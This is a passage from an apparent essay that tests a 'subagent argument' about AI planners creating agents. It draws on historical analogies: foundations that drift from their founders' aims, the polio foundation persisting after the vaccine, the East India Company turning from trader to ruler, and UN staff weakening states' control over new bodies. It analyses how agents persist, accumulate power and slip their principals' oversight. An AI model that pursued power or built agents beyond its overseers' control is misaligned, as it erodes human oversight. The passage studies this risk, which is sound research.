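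Fleishman regards disagreements between a trustee and the staff as a sign of health, and he fears that the campaign against perpetual foundations will deprive America of money for starting and supporting good civic organisations. The Ford Foundation has critics on the left too. The historian Karen Ferguson, cited by the Rockefeller Archive Center, argues that its work in Black communities aimed to domesticate the Black power movement.

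The second step of the subagent argument requires only a departure, whether good or bad. The Ford case supports this step in a limited form, because the foundation moved far from its founders' habits and from the later wishes of their heir, but not from its stated goal. Many people think the result was better than what the Fords would have done. That was luck from the founders' point of view, since nothing in the charter favoured a good departure over a bad one. The vague goal also made the departure hard to detect, because the family and the staff had no standard that both accepted.

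### Foundations with a closing date

John Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, concluded from the resignation that after his death his own foundation could come under people who did not share his principles. This had happened to the Ford Foundation even while a Ford sat on the board. He told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes, and they made the last grants in 2005.

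Much earlier, Julius Rosenwald, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, had required his fund to close within 25 years of his death, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent*. The fund is best known for building schools for Black children in the South. He thought donors should deal with the problems of their own generation and trust later generations to deal with theirs. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline, after committing more than $22 million.

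The fund nearly closed much sooner, during the Depression. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it survived only with grants from the Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations and a recovery in the price of Sears stock. A fund that spends quickly has smaller reserves, and this one depended on richer institutions that had kept more of their capital.

The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation to adopt a closing date. Its first charter, in 2000, said it would close several decades after its founders, Bill and Melinda Gates, died. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close on December 31, 2045, when he would be 90, and that he would give it virtually all his wealth. He expects it to spend more than $200 billion by then, depending on markets and inflation, according to Health Policy Watch. It spent just over $100 billion in its first 25 years, so average spending would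 rise from about $4 billion a year to $10 billion.

A closing date mainly keeps an institution from continuing by default. In the mid-1970s the Ford Foundation's assets fell from $3.1 billion to $1.7 billion within a year. Winfrey reports that the trustees, including Henry Ford II, considered closing it but instead cut the staff and budget nearly in half. If the charter had set a closing date, they would have needed a reason to continue past it. A closing date also limits how long people who never knew the founder can control the money.

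Rosenwald's rule does much less about early departures from a founder's aims. Under it, the Ford Foundation would have had to close by 1972, 25 years after Henry's death. That would have spared Henry II the quarrel over the hospital and his resignation. But the Gaither programme, the move to New York, the first sale of stock and the turn to civil rights would all have happened anyway.

A foundation's closing date can change. Gates brought his forward with advice from his board, and Rosenwald's trustees finished early. Neither change troubled anyone much, because both shortened the institution's life. Whether trustees who wanted more time could postpone the date depends on who can amend the charter and who would object.

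The organizations a foundation helps to create can continue after it closes. The Ford Foundation, for example, helped to found the Native American Rights Fund and Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch. The same problem arose with the planner told to make a million paperclips and stop. If a foundation sets its closing date in advance, its money may also run out before the work is finished, or years after the work has ended.

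## The polio foundation after the polio vaccine

In January 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to lead the fight against polio, a viral disease whose summer outbreaks crippled thousands of Americans, mostly children. Unlike most founders, he set a goal that could be completed. In 1955 a vaccine developed with the foundation's money proved effective, and polio soon became rare in the United States. The foundation still exists, but it is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

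Unlike Rosenwald, who gave his fund a closing date, Roosevelt set none for the polio foundation, so the people running it when the vaccine arrived had to decide whether to stop.

### Why polio needed an organisation

Roosevelt had polio and never walked unaided again. He was already president of a foundation at Warm Springs, Georgia, that helped people with the disease, and Time described his new plan as a national extension of that foundation. *The Dawn Of The National Foundation For Infantile Paralysis* (The President's Birthday Magazine, 1938) reprints his announcement, in which he spoke of a "constantly increasing accumulation of ruined lives".

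Roosevelt chose Basil O'Connor, his friend and former law partner, to run the foundation, and O'Connor stayed for more than thirty years. In *For Greener Fields*, O'Connor (1938) explained that under the earlier arrangement, many communities still lacked both the equipment and the medical skill to treat the after-effects of polio. Celebrations of the president's birthday had raised many millions of dollars, of which 30% went to Warm Springs and 70% to hospitals in the places that raised the money. A fixed split favours places that are good at raising money, but an epidemic may strike somewhere else.

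The new foundation could send money wherever polio appeared, and it raised most of that money in very small gifts. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send dimes straight to the White House and called the appeal the March of Dimes, a pun on the newsreel *The March of Time*. According to the March of Dimes, volunteers ran the foundation's 3,100 local chapters almost entirely by themselves. In 1954 contributions passed $64 million. PBS reports that the foundation was then receiving nearly half of all American donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were each a greater threat to public health.

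The money paid for patients' hospital care, for training physical therapists and doctors, and for iron lungs, which breathed for people whose chest muscles had failed. It also paid for research, whose priorities changed as scientists learned more. EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins* describes a turn towards the basic biology of the virus, with grants for vaccines coming later. Jonas Salk, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, had a grant to do the routine work of sorting polio viruses into types, and went on from there to make a vaccine. Nobody could have planned that in 1938. The foundation is a good example of the first step of the subagent argument because it could back a promising result when one turned up.

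### The trial of 1954

The foundation's network also made it possible to test the vaccine on an enormous scale. Meier, in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, puts the direct costs at over $5 million. Parents had to agree to their children taking part, and *American Heritage* attributes their willingness partly to many of them having volunteered for the March of Dimes.

The foundation first planned to vaccinate second-graders whose parents requested it and compare them with all the first- and third-graders. This design was simple to run, but a doctor could easily find out which children had been vaccinated, which might influence a diagnosis. So in other areas, half of the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and only an evaluation centre at the University of Michigan held the code showing which children got which. The centre's report, *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis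 Vaccine Field Trial* (1955), covers 1,829,916 children, of whom about 423,000 received the full course of vaccine.

| Group | Children | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo areas, vaccinated | 200,745 | 33 | 16 |
| Placebo areas, placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57 |
| Other areas, vaccinated | 221,998 | 38 | 17 |
| Other areas, first and third grades | 725,173 | 330 | 46 |

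In the placebo areas, the vaccine prevented about 70% of the cases that doctors classed as paralytic polio, though some of those children probably had other illnesses. It was 80% to 90% effective against laboratory-confirmed cases. The Michigan centre announced the result on April 12, 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. According to Time, the United States had nearly 58,000 cases in 1952, the worst year, and fewer than 1,000 by 1962.

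### What to do with 3,100 chapters

O'Connor had expected this since 1951, when Salk began work on the vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), a study based on the foundation's archives, recounts a lunch that year between O'Connor and Melvin Glasser, whom O'Connor knew from the Red Cross. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors and said that his automobile was "going to be declared obsolete". He asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

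The two men and the executive director, Raymond Barrows, considered whether the foundation would have to close or could turn its volunteers, fundraising and research to another problem. Early in 1954 they brought in outside researchers. Gallup asked 2,000 Americans what they knew about the foundation and what else they might support. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. The studies suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health work if it kept its local chapters and its middle-class core of volunteers. O'Connor concluded that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

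Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for judging proposals. An essential one was that the new programme be broader than the polio programme, which ruled out closing the foundation or only finishing its work on polio. Another was that the problem it addressed threaten people of every region and class, because that would suit an appeal for small gifts. Glasser found 16 neglected areas, including alcoholism and juvenile delinquency, and narrowed them to four: old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects.

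The leaders made their choice at a meeting in the Bahamas in November 1956. O'Connor thought that the public regarded help for the old as welfare and that such work would not interest the chapters. Mental illness was widespread, but the foundation could apply little of its research to it, had no obvious work to offer volunteers, and expected stigma to hamper fundraising. Arthritis and birth defects, like polio, crippled children, who needed similar rehabilitation. The foundation's medical director, Thomas Rivers, also thought that a virus might cause arthritis.

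O'Connor had earlier rated mental health much higher. In an interview published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that on the day of the vaccine announcement he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans. She urged him to take it on and thought it "a great shame" that he did not. The leaders were looking for a problem that fitted their organisation, and mental health did not. That is a sensible way to use a specialised organisation, but it means the foundation's existing methods helped determine its new purpose.

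### Sills and the succession of goals

The sociologist David Sills drew on the Columbia interviews for *The Volunteers* (1957), a book about the foundation shortly before polio was defeated. He later set out the ideas behind the book in the sociological half of *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article by Banton and Sills. *Voluntary Associations* describes two ways an organisation's goals can change.

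Goal displacement happens when people come to treat an organisation's procedures, or their own positions in it, as ends in themselves. For example, a union leader who dreads returning to factory work may put more effort into staying in office than into helping the members. Goal succession, a term from Peter Blau's 1955 study of two government agencies, happens when an organisation achieves its goal, or events make the goal irrelevant, and it adopts another. Blau thought that success creates pressure to find new objectives, because an organisation needs to give its members incentives and justify its existence.

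Sills predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully to the end of polio. He argued that its volunteers had already turned it "into something other than a special purpose association". If so, part of the pressure to continue came from ordinary members, who valued the organisation for more than its stated goal. Sills considered his prediction confirmed by 1967, when the foundation was still a successful health charity.

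The foundation had commissioned the Columbia research while it was deciding what to do next, so it had an interest in a favourable answer. Sills also had few cases to compare it with, because organisations seldom achieve their goals so clearly. In some of his other examples, changing circumstances had made the original goal less relevant. The Townsend Organization campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression. When prosperity returned, it offered recreation to old people and sold goods to sustain itself, and its membership fell sharply. The American Red Cross added public health work and a blood donor programme after the world wars, and it grew. But Sills also mentions the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which opposed British rule in America and dissolved once they had achieved their purpose. Goal succession is therefore common enough to need explaining, but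 it doesn't always happen.

### A goal without an end

On July 22, 1958, O'Connor announced the new programme at the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York. The foundation would continue its work on polio and add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. It dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name, and O'Connor described it as a "flexible force" that could meet new health problems.

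Polio could end, but there will always be new health problems. This difference matters more for the third step of the subagent argument than the choice of diseases does. Even the organisation's narrower aims since the polio vaccine have been hard to complete. In 2003 it launched a campaign to cut the rate of premature birth by at least 15% by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the organisation extended the campaign to 2020.

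Many donors did not follow. Contributions fell for ten years, starting as soon as the vaccine succeeded. They did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. People had answered the 1954 surveys about their loyalty while polio still terrified them, so the surveys were a poor guide to what they would do once it was gone.

By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the policy in 1960. That year he also told chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new medical research fund at headquarters, and he committed the foundation to helping build and run an institute for Salk in California. The foundation's original task included helping people already paralysed by polio, for whom the vaccine did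 nothing. Closing the foundation would also have ended their support, but if it had confined itself to finishing that task, it could have spent more of its shrinking income on them.

The new programme also led to a quarrel with the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, which had twice suggested a merger. Its chapters then voted to stay separate and asked O'Connor to wait a year before entering the field. He refused, saying that diseases "are not the personal property of individual organizations". But in 1964 he gave up the arthritis programme to a reorganised Arthritis Foundation, led by his own director of medical care. That left birth defects as the polio foundation's main cause, and contributions rose the following year for the first time in a decade. Its decision to hand over one of its two main new programmes suggests that the polio foundation was not bent on expansion.

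### Continuing and resisting

An organisation can continue operating without resisting closure. It resists closure when it acts against people who could shut it down or cut off its money, or hides facts from them that might lead them to do so. O'Connor would have been resisting closure if he had delayed the vaccine, played down the trial's result, or told donors that their dimes were for polio while he spent them on arthritis. He would also have been resisting it if he had found a way around a vote by the chapters or a court order to dissolve the foundation.

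O'Connor did almost the opposite. The foundation paid for the trial that made its main work obsolete and let outsiders judge the result. A failed vaccine would have left it with years of work and a frightened public eager to give. O'Connor announced the change of mission on radio, television and newsreels, so later donors could know what their money was for.

Some of the foundation's work after 1955 was still on polio, because a vaccine protects only those who take it. Mawdsley (2016) describes how the foundation recruited teenagers under the motto Teens Against Polio, and calls them "a Trojan horse in the battle for public support and donations". The campaign served both the foundation's mission and its budget, so it is hard to tell which came first.

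The foundation had a good case for reusing its existing organization. In 1958 it had more than 80,000 volunteers and long experience with viruses and childhood disease, which a new charity would have needed years to build. By late 1964 it was supporting 51 centres for the treatment and study of birth defects. Roosevelt had died in 1945 and could neither agree to the change nor object to it, but the foundation's supporters could refuse to take part. Many donors stopped giving and an unexpected number of volunteers left, while others stayed and paid for the new work.

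Nobody ordered the foundation to close, so its history doesn't show whether it would have obeyed. Its survival alone is weak evidence that it would have refused, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose an organisation that would obey an order to close has a 90% chance of continuing if no order comes, and one that would defy the order is certain to continue. Seeing an organisation continue without an order then raises the odds that it is the defiant kind by a factor of only 1.1. Suppose instead that someone gives the order, and that the obedient kind has a 5% chance of still running a year later and the defiant kind a 95% chance. Finding the organisation still running would then raise the odds by a factor of 19.

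The third step of the subagent argument, however, requires only that an agent persist. The foundation did so openly and for defensible reasons, which supports a mild form of the step. An organisation created for a task does not stop just because the task is finished, unless someone has arranged for that in advance. The foundation was limited by its need to ask the public for money every year. When people gave less, it had to merge chapters and cut programmes. An organisation with an endowment or trading profits can continue for much longer without anyone having to renew their consent.

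## The East India Company's change from trader to ruler

On the last day of 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the sole English right to trade with Asia. Their company spent most of its first 150 years buying pepper, cotton, silk and tea. By the mid-1850s it no longer traded. It governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent and had a larger army than many countries.

The East India Company mostly funded itself, first through trade and later by taxing people who had no say in its affairs, whereas the polio foundation relied on donations. The company's history is a test of the fourth step of the subagent argument, that an agent gains power at other people's expense.

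### A company for a distant trade

In September 1599, 101 merchants and citizens pledged £30,133 for a voyage. *The Constitution of the First English East India Company* recounts that they asked the queen to incorporate them because a trade "so far remote from hence" needed "a joint and a united stock". The first fleet would be away for about two years, and few merchants could tie up so much money alone or absorb the loss of a ship.

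The queen's ministers refused at first, because they hoped to make peace with Spain, which claimed much of the East. When the talks failed the following year, the queen granted the charter, and subscriptions for the first voyage reached £68,373. According to British History Online, the charter went to the Earl of Cumberland and 215 others. Cumberland had sold the merchants their flagship, a warship he had built to raid Spanish trade, so the founders must have expected some fighting at sea.

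The East India Company received a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with the countries between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan. A governor and 24 committee members, chosen every July, would manage the business, and the Company could fine or imprison employees who broke its rules. The Crown gained import duties and a fleet of armed ships it could call on in wartime, at almost no public expense. The Crown could also cancel the monopoly at two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the country.

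The *Charter of the East India Company* lists its purposes as the honour of the nation, the wealth of its people, more navigation and more "lawful traffick". Ruling territory is not among them. The Dutch expressly allowed the rival company they founded in 1602 to make war, build forts and establish colonies, powers the English merchants did not have in 1600.

### From warehouse guards to tax collectors

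In 1616 the Company's largest post in the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of northern India, had twelve English residents. They lived in one house in the port of Surat, and the Mughal authorities could expel them at any time. The Company preferred treaties to forts because treaties were cheaper.

But goods had to wait in warehouses for the yearly ships, and European rivals or local rulers could seize them. So the Company acquired land for its main settlements at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta and fortified them. The forts needed soldiers. According to Inkstick Media's *The Company and the State*, the Company had the right from 1661 to raise them and to make or break peace. For decades, though, it employed only a few guards. In the 1740s, war between Britain and France spread to India, and the French company began to back claimants to Indian thrones in return for trading privileges, as did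 the English company.

Soldiers also needed regular pay, but a trading company earned money when a cargo reached the market. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, quotes a Dutch visitor to Calcutta who thought if the English ever lost power there, the cause would probably be the "heavy expences" of their military establishment. The Company solved this problem by acquiring the right to tax.

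In June 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal captured Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook it and then conspired with the nawab's commanders and bankers to replace him. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against some 50,000, but several of the opposing commanders had already changed sides. The historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". One of the defectors, Mir Jafar, became nawab. In the title of his chapter on the next few years, Muir (1915) describes the Company as a kingmaker with "power without responsibility".

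In 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The next year the Mughal emperor, by then too weak to refuse, granted the Company the right to collect taxes and customs duties in Bengal, the richest province in India.

The army could now help collect the taxes that paid for it. Military spending took 81% of the revenue of the Company's three main territories in 1796–97. New territory brought in more revenue but also new neighbours to fear, which gave the Company a reason to enlarge the army again. Roy finds that the Company expanded its army more from immediate anxieties about Indian powers than from long-term planning.

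The Company also sold protection to the neighbouring state of Awadh. From the mid-1780s to the early 1790s, these payments took about 74% of Awadh's revenue. Roy holds the English partly responsible for the resulting bankruptcy. In the nineteenth century, British observers cited the weakness of Awadh's ruler as a reason to take over the state.

Most of the figures below are Roy's estimates.

| Period | Revenue of British India | Revenue of Indian states | Troops |
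|---|---|---|---|
| 1757–64 | £3 million (1764) | No estimate | 3,000 (at Plassey, 1757) |
| 1800–08 | £8 million (1800) | £14–21 million (1800) | 153,000 (1808) |
| 1818–32 | £13 million (1818) | No estimate | 130,000 (1832) |
| 1853–57 | £21 million (1853) | £13 million (1853) | 350,000 (1857) |

The last troop figure includes 39,000 military police and all British soldiers in India, some of whom were Crown troops. Counts for earlier years also vary. The National Army Museum puts the Company's army at 250,000 in the early nineteenth century, far above the table's figure for 1808, perhaps because its count includes more kinds of troops.

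Much of the revenue the Company gained between 1800 and 1853 was revenue that Indian rulers had lost. All the governments in India together collected £22–29 million in 1800 and £34 million in 1853, while the Company's share rose from about a third to over 60%.

### The Bengal famine

Four years after the Company took over Bengal's taxes, drought and bad harvests brought on a famine. It lasted until 1773 and killed as many as ten million people, a third of the population, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Portal also lists British economic and administrative policies among the causes. The death toll is very uncertain because Bengal had no census, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* describes the famine as poorly documented.

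Historians disagree about how many of these people would have survived under another government. Many people in India and Bangladesh blame the famine on the Company's greed. The economist Thomas Malthus, by contrast, saw famine in general as nature's check on overpopulation and used India as an example. The evidence on taxes counts heavily against the Company. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported to the directors that net tax collections were higher in 1771 than in 1768, although at least a third of the inhabitants had died.

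The Company's share of the blame for the famine is harder to measure because it had not caused the drought, had controlled the taxes for only a few years, and still collected them largely through Indian officials. Nobody can say precisely how many people the nawab's government would have saved. But the Company had taken over a country's revenue without accepting much duty to the people who paid it, and the first concern in Britain was the famine's effect on the price of Company stock.

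Roy notes that the famine also destroyed some of the revenue the Company had gained in Bengal. An agent that controls other people's livelihoods can do enormous harm through indifference, even when the harm leaves the agent worse off.

### Employees against directors

The Company's directors in London had trouble with their employees long before the Company had an empire. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used the Company's records to reconstruct the routes of 4,572 voyages. They found that many captains ignored orders to return promptly and instead sailed from port to port in Asia, trading for themselves.

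The Company was partly responsible for this private trade. By 1680 it had given up trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals, and it allowed ships' officers cargo space for their own goods. It leased its ships, so it had to pay the owners fees when captains came home late, and these may have reached 36% of profits in some seasons. The directors tried oaths, bonds and rewards for punctual captains. Edward Barlow, a first mate, had to swear such an oath in 1682. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how others had kept theirs, and later became a private trader himself.

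The captains' disobedience also helped the Company in ways that nobody had planned, as a departure from instructions did at the Ford Foundation. The captains visited ports that few merchants had connected before, and built a trading network that gave the Company better information and more reliable supplies. The Dutch kept tighter control from a headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, and failed to develop direct trade with China.

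Some private trade was also part of the Company's bargain with its staff. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that the chance to trade privately and the threat of dismissal together made contracts work over such a distance. An employee with a profitable business on the side had more to lose if the directors dismissed him. On this view, private trade was partly a form of pay, though it looks like agency loss.

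Company officials profited personally from installing and removing rulers in Bengal. The nawabs they installed rewarded them with large gifts, and Clive returned to Britain very rich. Critics called such men "nabobs". The Company was left with the wars and debts that followed these changes of ruler.

### The Company against its charter

The Company as a whole also departed from its original purpose, but it was not simply disobeying the Crown, which had expanded its lawful powers to include raising soldiers and making war. The charter of 1600 did not provide for an empire, but by the time Clive acted for the Company, it already had some of the powers of a state.

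In other matters the Company openly defied authority. In the 1690s the House of Commons resolved that all English subjects could trade with the East unless Parliament forbade it. According to *The Government of India*, the Company told its agents in Asia to ignore such resolutions and show no mercy to rival English traders. Unlike the polio foundation, it was resisting people who were trying to limit it. The Company also sometimes evaded minor rules. Ships over 500 tons had to carry a chaplain, and Erikson and Bearman found that the Company sometimes reported a ship's size as 499 tons to avoid this.

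Roy cites the historian P. J. Marshall, who found that for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned war and new territory as contrary to the interests of a trading company. The Company kept acquiring territory during those years.

### Six to eight months away

Distance helps to explain both the employees' disobedience and the Company's conquests. A letter took six to eight months to travel between London and India, so a question and its answer took at least a year. The battle of Plassey came almost exactly a year after the nawab captured Calcutta, so the directors had no practical way to decide whether Clive should overthrow the nawab.

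They could punish people afterwards, but that took years and depended on evidence from far away. Most of their information came from employees, and the officers who carried it home often had private business to hide.

Delay also made decisions harder to reverse. By the time the directors learned that their officials had gained a province, the Company might already be receiving its taxes, paying a larger army and protecting new allies. Giving the province back would have meant losing the revenue while keeping many of the debts, so directors who disapproved of a conquest could still have good reasons to keep it.

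The Company's control over its captains depended on more than distance. After 1760 it sent more ships to fewer ports as it tightened its hold on the captains, and in the 1780s it reformed the system under which shipowners sold captaincies. Voyages were still about as long as before, but better rules and more money made up for some of the delay.

### Why the Company gathered power

Much of the Company's history fits the idea that power was an instrumental goal. Soldiers protected the warehouses, and taxes paid the soldiers and helped buy goods for export. The Dutch and French companies also fortified their posts and interfered in Asian politics, although they had different owners and constitutions. One would expect this similarity if power helps with many different aims.

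It is less clear that power served the Company's shareholders. The Company's debt rose from 120% of its annual revenue in 1793 to over 300% in 1809, and the government had to rescue it more than once. The directors might well have declined an empire if they could have weighed its whole cost in advance. Instead, officials in India made a series of smaller decisions, each in response to an immediate threat or shortage of money. Power was a useful means to their ends, even when it was a poor investment for the shareholders.

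Some of these people were also enriching themselves. Erikson and Bearman describe a standard account in which English private traders, trying to avoid taxes, drew the Company and then the British government into local politics. That account fits the events in Bengal between 1757 and 1765 well, but it explains the later conquests less well, because many came after Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, had raised officials' pay and banned many of them from private trade.

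British support mattered throughout. The Company could call on the Royal Navy, and Crown regiments served in India from 1753. At one time duties on Company imports supplied a tenth of the British government's revenue, and Hutkova, Dal Bó and colleagues (2025) argue in *Company-state at home* that the Company was an important part of Britain's fiscal system. A principal that profits from its agent's power, as the government did, has less reason to restrain that agent. The government also found it hard to intervene, according to the historian Søren Mentz, because it was caught between competing private interests.

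The Company's expansion depended most on events in India. In the late 1680s, it fought the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb and lost. After his death in 1707, the empire broke up and its successors fought each other for revenue. Many of them paid for their wars by giving land and tax rights to military commanders, which left them with less money for the next war. The Company held Bengal, where the land yielded £52 in revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with about £33 for the Peshwa, a Maratha ruler and one of its main rivals. The Company also raised 90% of its war finance in India, much of it from people who might otherwise have lent to its opponents.

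Two founders of the Levant Company, which traded with Turkey, helped to create the East India Company. The Levant Company also sent out armed ships, but it never ruled any part of the Ottoman Empire. A commercial purpose can lead to the pursuit of power, as the fourth step predicts, but in this case it led to an empire only when the neighbours were weak and the home government was willing to help.

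### How Parliament regained control

By 1773 the Company needed a government loan to survive, and Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it. Parliament created a governor-general in Bengal with some authority over Madras and Bombay, and a Supreme Court at Calcutta with English judges. But it did not define the boundary between the court's authority and the Bengal government's. *Hastings's Administration* describes the resulting conflict.

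A second act, in 1784, went further by having a board of six privy councillors oversee how the Company governed India, while the directors kept control of trade, according to History Home's *1784 India Act*. Parliament also declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Pitt's India Act*.

The Company went on to defeat Mysore in 1799 and take much of the Marathas' land in the wars of 1803–04 and 1817–18. Distance still gave governors-general a great deal of freedom, and the directors objected to the conduct of one, Lord Wellesley. But during the wars with Napoleon, British ministers came to see expansion in India as a defence against France, so the state was less interested in stopping it even though it was by then better able to control the Company.

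In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India, but let it keep its monopoly of the tea trade and of trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended the rest of the monopoly and ordered the Company to stop trading. The Company was to govern India for another twenty years in trust for the Crown, with a fund of £2 million to secure its shareholders' dividends. Its founders had created it to trade, but its only remaining purpose was to govern, which it had taken on later.

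In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and many rulers and ordinary people joined them. Perhaps 800,000 Indians died in the fighting and in the famines and epidemics that followed. Parliament ended Company rule in August 1858 with *An Act for the better Government of India*, which transferred the Company's territories, revenues and powers to the Crown. Much of the organisation survived under the Crown. The directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister for India, and the Company's London staff moved into his department.

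The Company continued for another sixteen years with little to do except pay dividends. In March 1873, according to Hansard, the House of Commons resolved to buy out the shareholders, using an option in the act of 1833. Under the *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873*, the dividend ended on 30 April 1874, and the Company was dissolved soon afterwards.

Parliament could do all this because the Company never became independent of Britain. Its directors and shareholders lived under British law, its privileges came up for renewal about every twenty years, and it needed the navy and sometimes money from the Treasury. Even so, Company rule lasted 85 years after Parliament's first major act to control it. The process left most of the harm to Indians without remedy, because Parliament was recovering its own authority rather than restoring theirs. The Crown kept the land, the taxes and much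 of the army, and Britain ruled India until 1947.

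## International organisations that create further organisations

The East India Company got its powers directly from the British state. Governments today delegate work to international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), whose members are states but which have permanent career staff. These staff often help set up further organisations. A government that wants to restrain one of these newer organisations is dealing with an agent that another of its agents helped design.

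International organisations that create further organisations are the closest human analogy to a planner building an agent. The governments correspond to the requesters, the staff of the existing organisation to the planner, and the new organisation to the agent. The analogy therefore tests the fifth step of the subagent argument, that controls on a creator do not extend to what it creates.

### Counting the offspring

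In "The Making of Global Governance", the first chapter of *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson argues that staff of existing international organisations help design new ones and use that role to weaken governments' control over the new organisations. She took a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from a standard yearbook and traced how each began. Before 1945, states designed them all without such staff. Staff helped design about 40% of the organisations founded between 1945 and 1949, and 55% to 80% of those founded in each later decade. The share for the whole sample is 65%.

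That figure includes cases in which the staff did little more than supply information or run the meetings. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, divided the 180 organisations into three groups by the role staff played. States alone created about 65. For about 80 more, the staff only provided support, as far as the records show. Staff clearly helped to shape the remaining 35 or so, about a fifth of the sample. The true number may be higher, because Johnson and Urpelainen assumed that staff only provided support wherever the records were vague.

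Johnson looked at four formal controls that governments can build into an organisation. Her cases include a weakened example of each.

| Control | Strong form | Weakened form |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only states pay | Two other international bodies pay part of the climate panel's costs |
| Oversight meetings | All members meet often to review the work | The World Food Program's full membership never meets to oversee it |
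| Veto | Any one state can block a decision | The International Energy Agency decides by majority |
| Seats | Only government officials sit on the board | Activists and staff of other agencies sit on the board of the UN's AIDS programme |

She found that the more the staff set the terms of the design, the weaker these controls tended to be. *Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby 2015), a review of the book, reports that when staff designed an organisation with little or no input from states, the chance that states would hold oversight meetings at least once a year was 46 percentage points lower. A chance of 80%, for example, would fall to 34%. This is a large effect, but it describes the extreme case, and most of the 65% are far from that extreme.

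Johnson's comparison also differs slightly from the one the fifth step calls for. It is between organisations that staff helped to design and organisations that states designed alone. Only the individual cases can show whether the controls on a parent organisation carry over to the organisations it creates.

### Six agencies design their replacement

By the early 1990s, six parts of the United Nations system were running separate programmes against AIDS. The WHO ran the leading one, which raised $37 million in 1987 and by 1990 had agreed to set up programmes in 155 countries. The World Bank and the UN bodies for children, development, education and population ran the others.

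The governments that paid for most of this work grew tired of six competing programmes. In 1993 the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands and other donors demanded a single new organisation to take over all of them. A Swedish official said the donors wanted "one voice" on where the disease was and how to treat it. The staff of the six agencies opposed the plan, which would take away their programmes, and vowed to block it.

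The donors threatened to cut off the money, but Johnson and Urpelainen argue that the threat was not credible. The agencies had the medical knowledge, the data and the contacts in poor countries, and a new body would fail if they withheld them. So the donors let the six agencies design the new organisation through a joint committee. Peter Piot, a doctor at the WHO, chaired the committee and later became the new body's first director.

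The staff first wanted a board that they would choose and that would make all spending and hiring decisions. The Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), which began work in 1996, had a milder design. States took turns in 22 board seats, each of the six agencies had a permanent seat, and five more seats went to civil society groups, which no UN body had put on its board before.

The donors got the single organisation they had asked for, UNAIDS, but not a guaranteed place on its board or a board made up only of governments. They kept some important controls, since states filled two-thirds of the seats and, as Busby notes, the civil society members did not have full votes. UNAIDS also still needed the donors' money.

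The usual theory of delegation implies that the donors should have given the agencies very little freedom, since the two sides wanted such different things. In Johnson and Urpelainen's mathematical model, wider disagreement can instead lead the principal to give the agent more freedom. This requires that the principal needs the agent's expertise, that the work is burdensome to the agent, and that the agent wants less change than the principal does. Such an agent has little reason to do the work well. The principal can motivate it by letting it shape the result to its own liking, and a more reluctant agent needs more freedom before it will make the effort.

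An agent that wants a project more than its principal does has much less bargaining power. Around 1980, staff of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) drew up more than 60 projects for cleaning up the Caribbean. The United States, which supplied about a third of UNEP's $40 million budget, thought the staff too ambitious and cut its contribution. The staff stayed in the negotiations anyway, under closer supervision, and the 1983 agreement contained none of the specific targets they had wanted. In this case, controlling the designer did affect the design. An AI planner might have no programmes of its own to protect, and so need no inducement to take part, but a requester who needed its expertise would still find it hard to insist on a different design.

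### The panel that Washington proposed

The donors wanted something like UNAIDS, but in Johnson's main case the staff brought about a kind of organisation that the most powerful governments had opposed.

In 1985, UNEP's staff set out to create an international body on climate change, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other states preferred to leave the subject to their own national agencies. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization held conferences and lobbied Washington. Then, with an international council of scientists, they set up an advisory group on greenhouse gases without waiting for governments.

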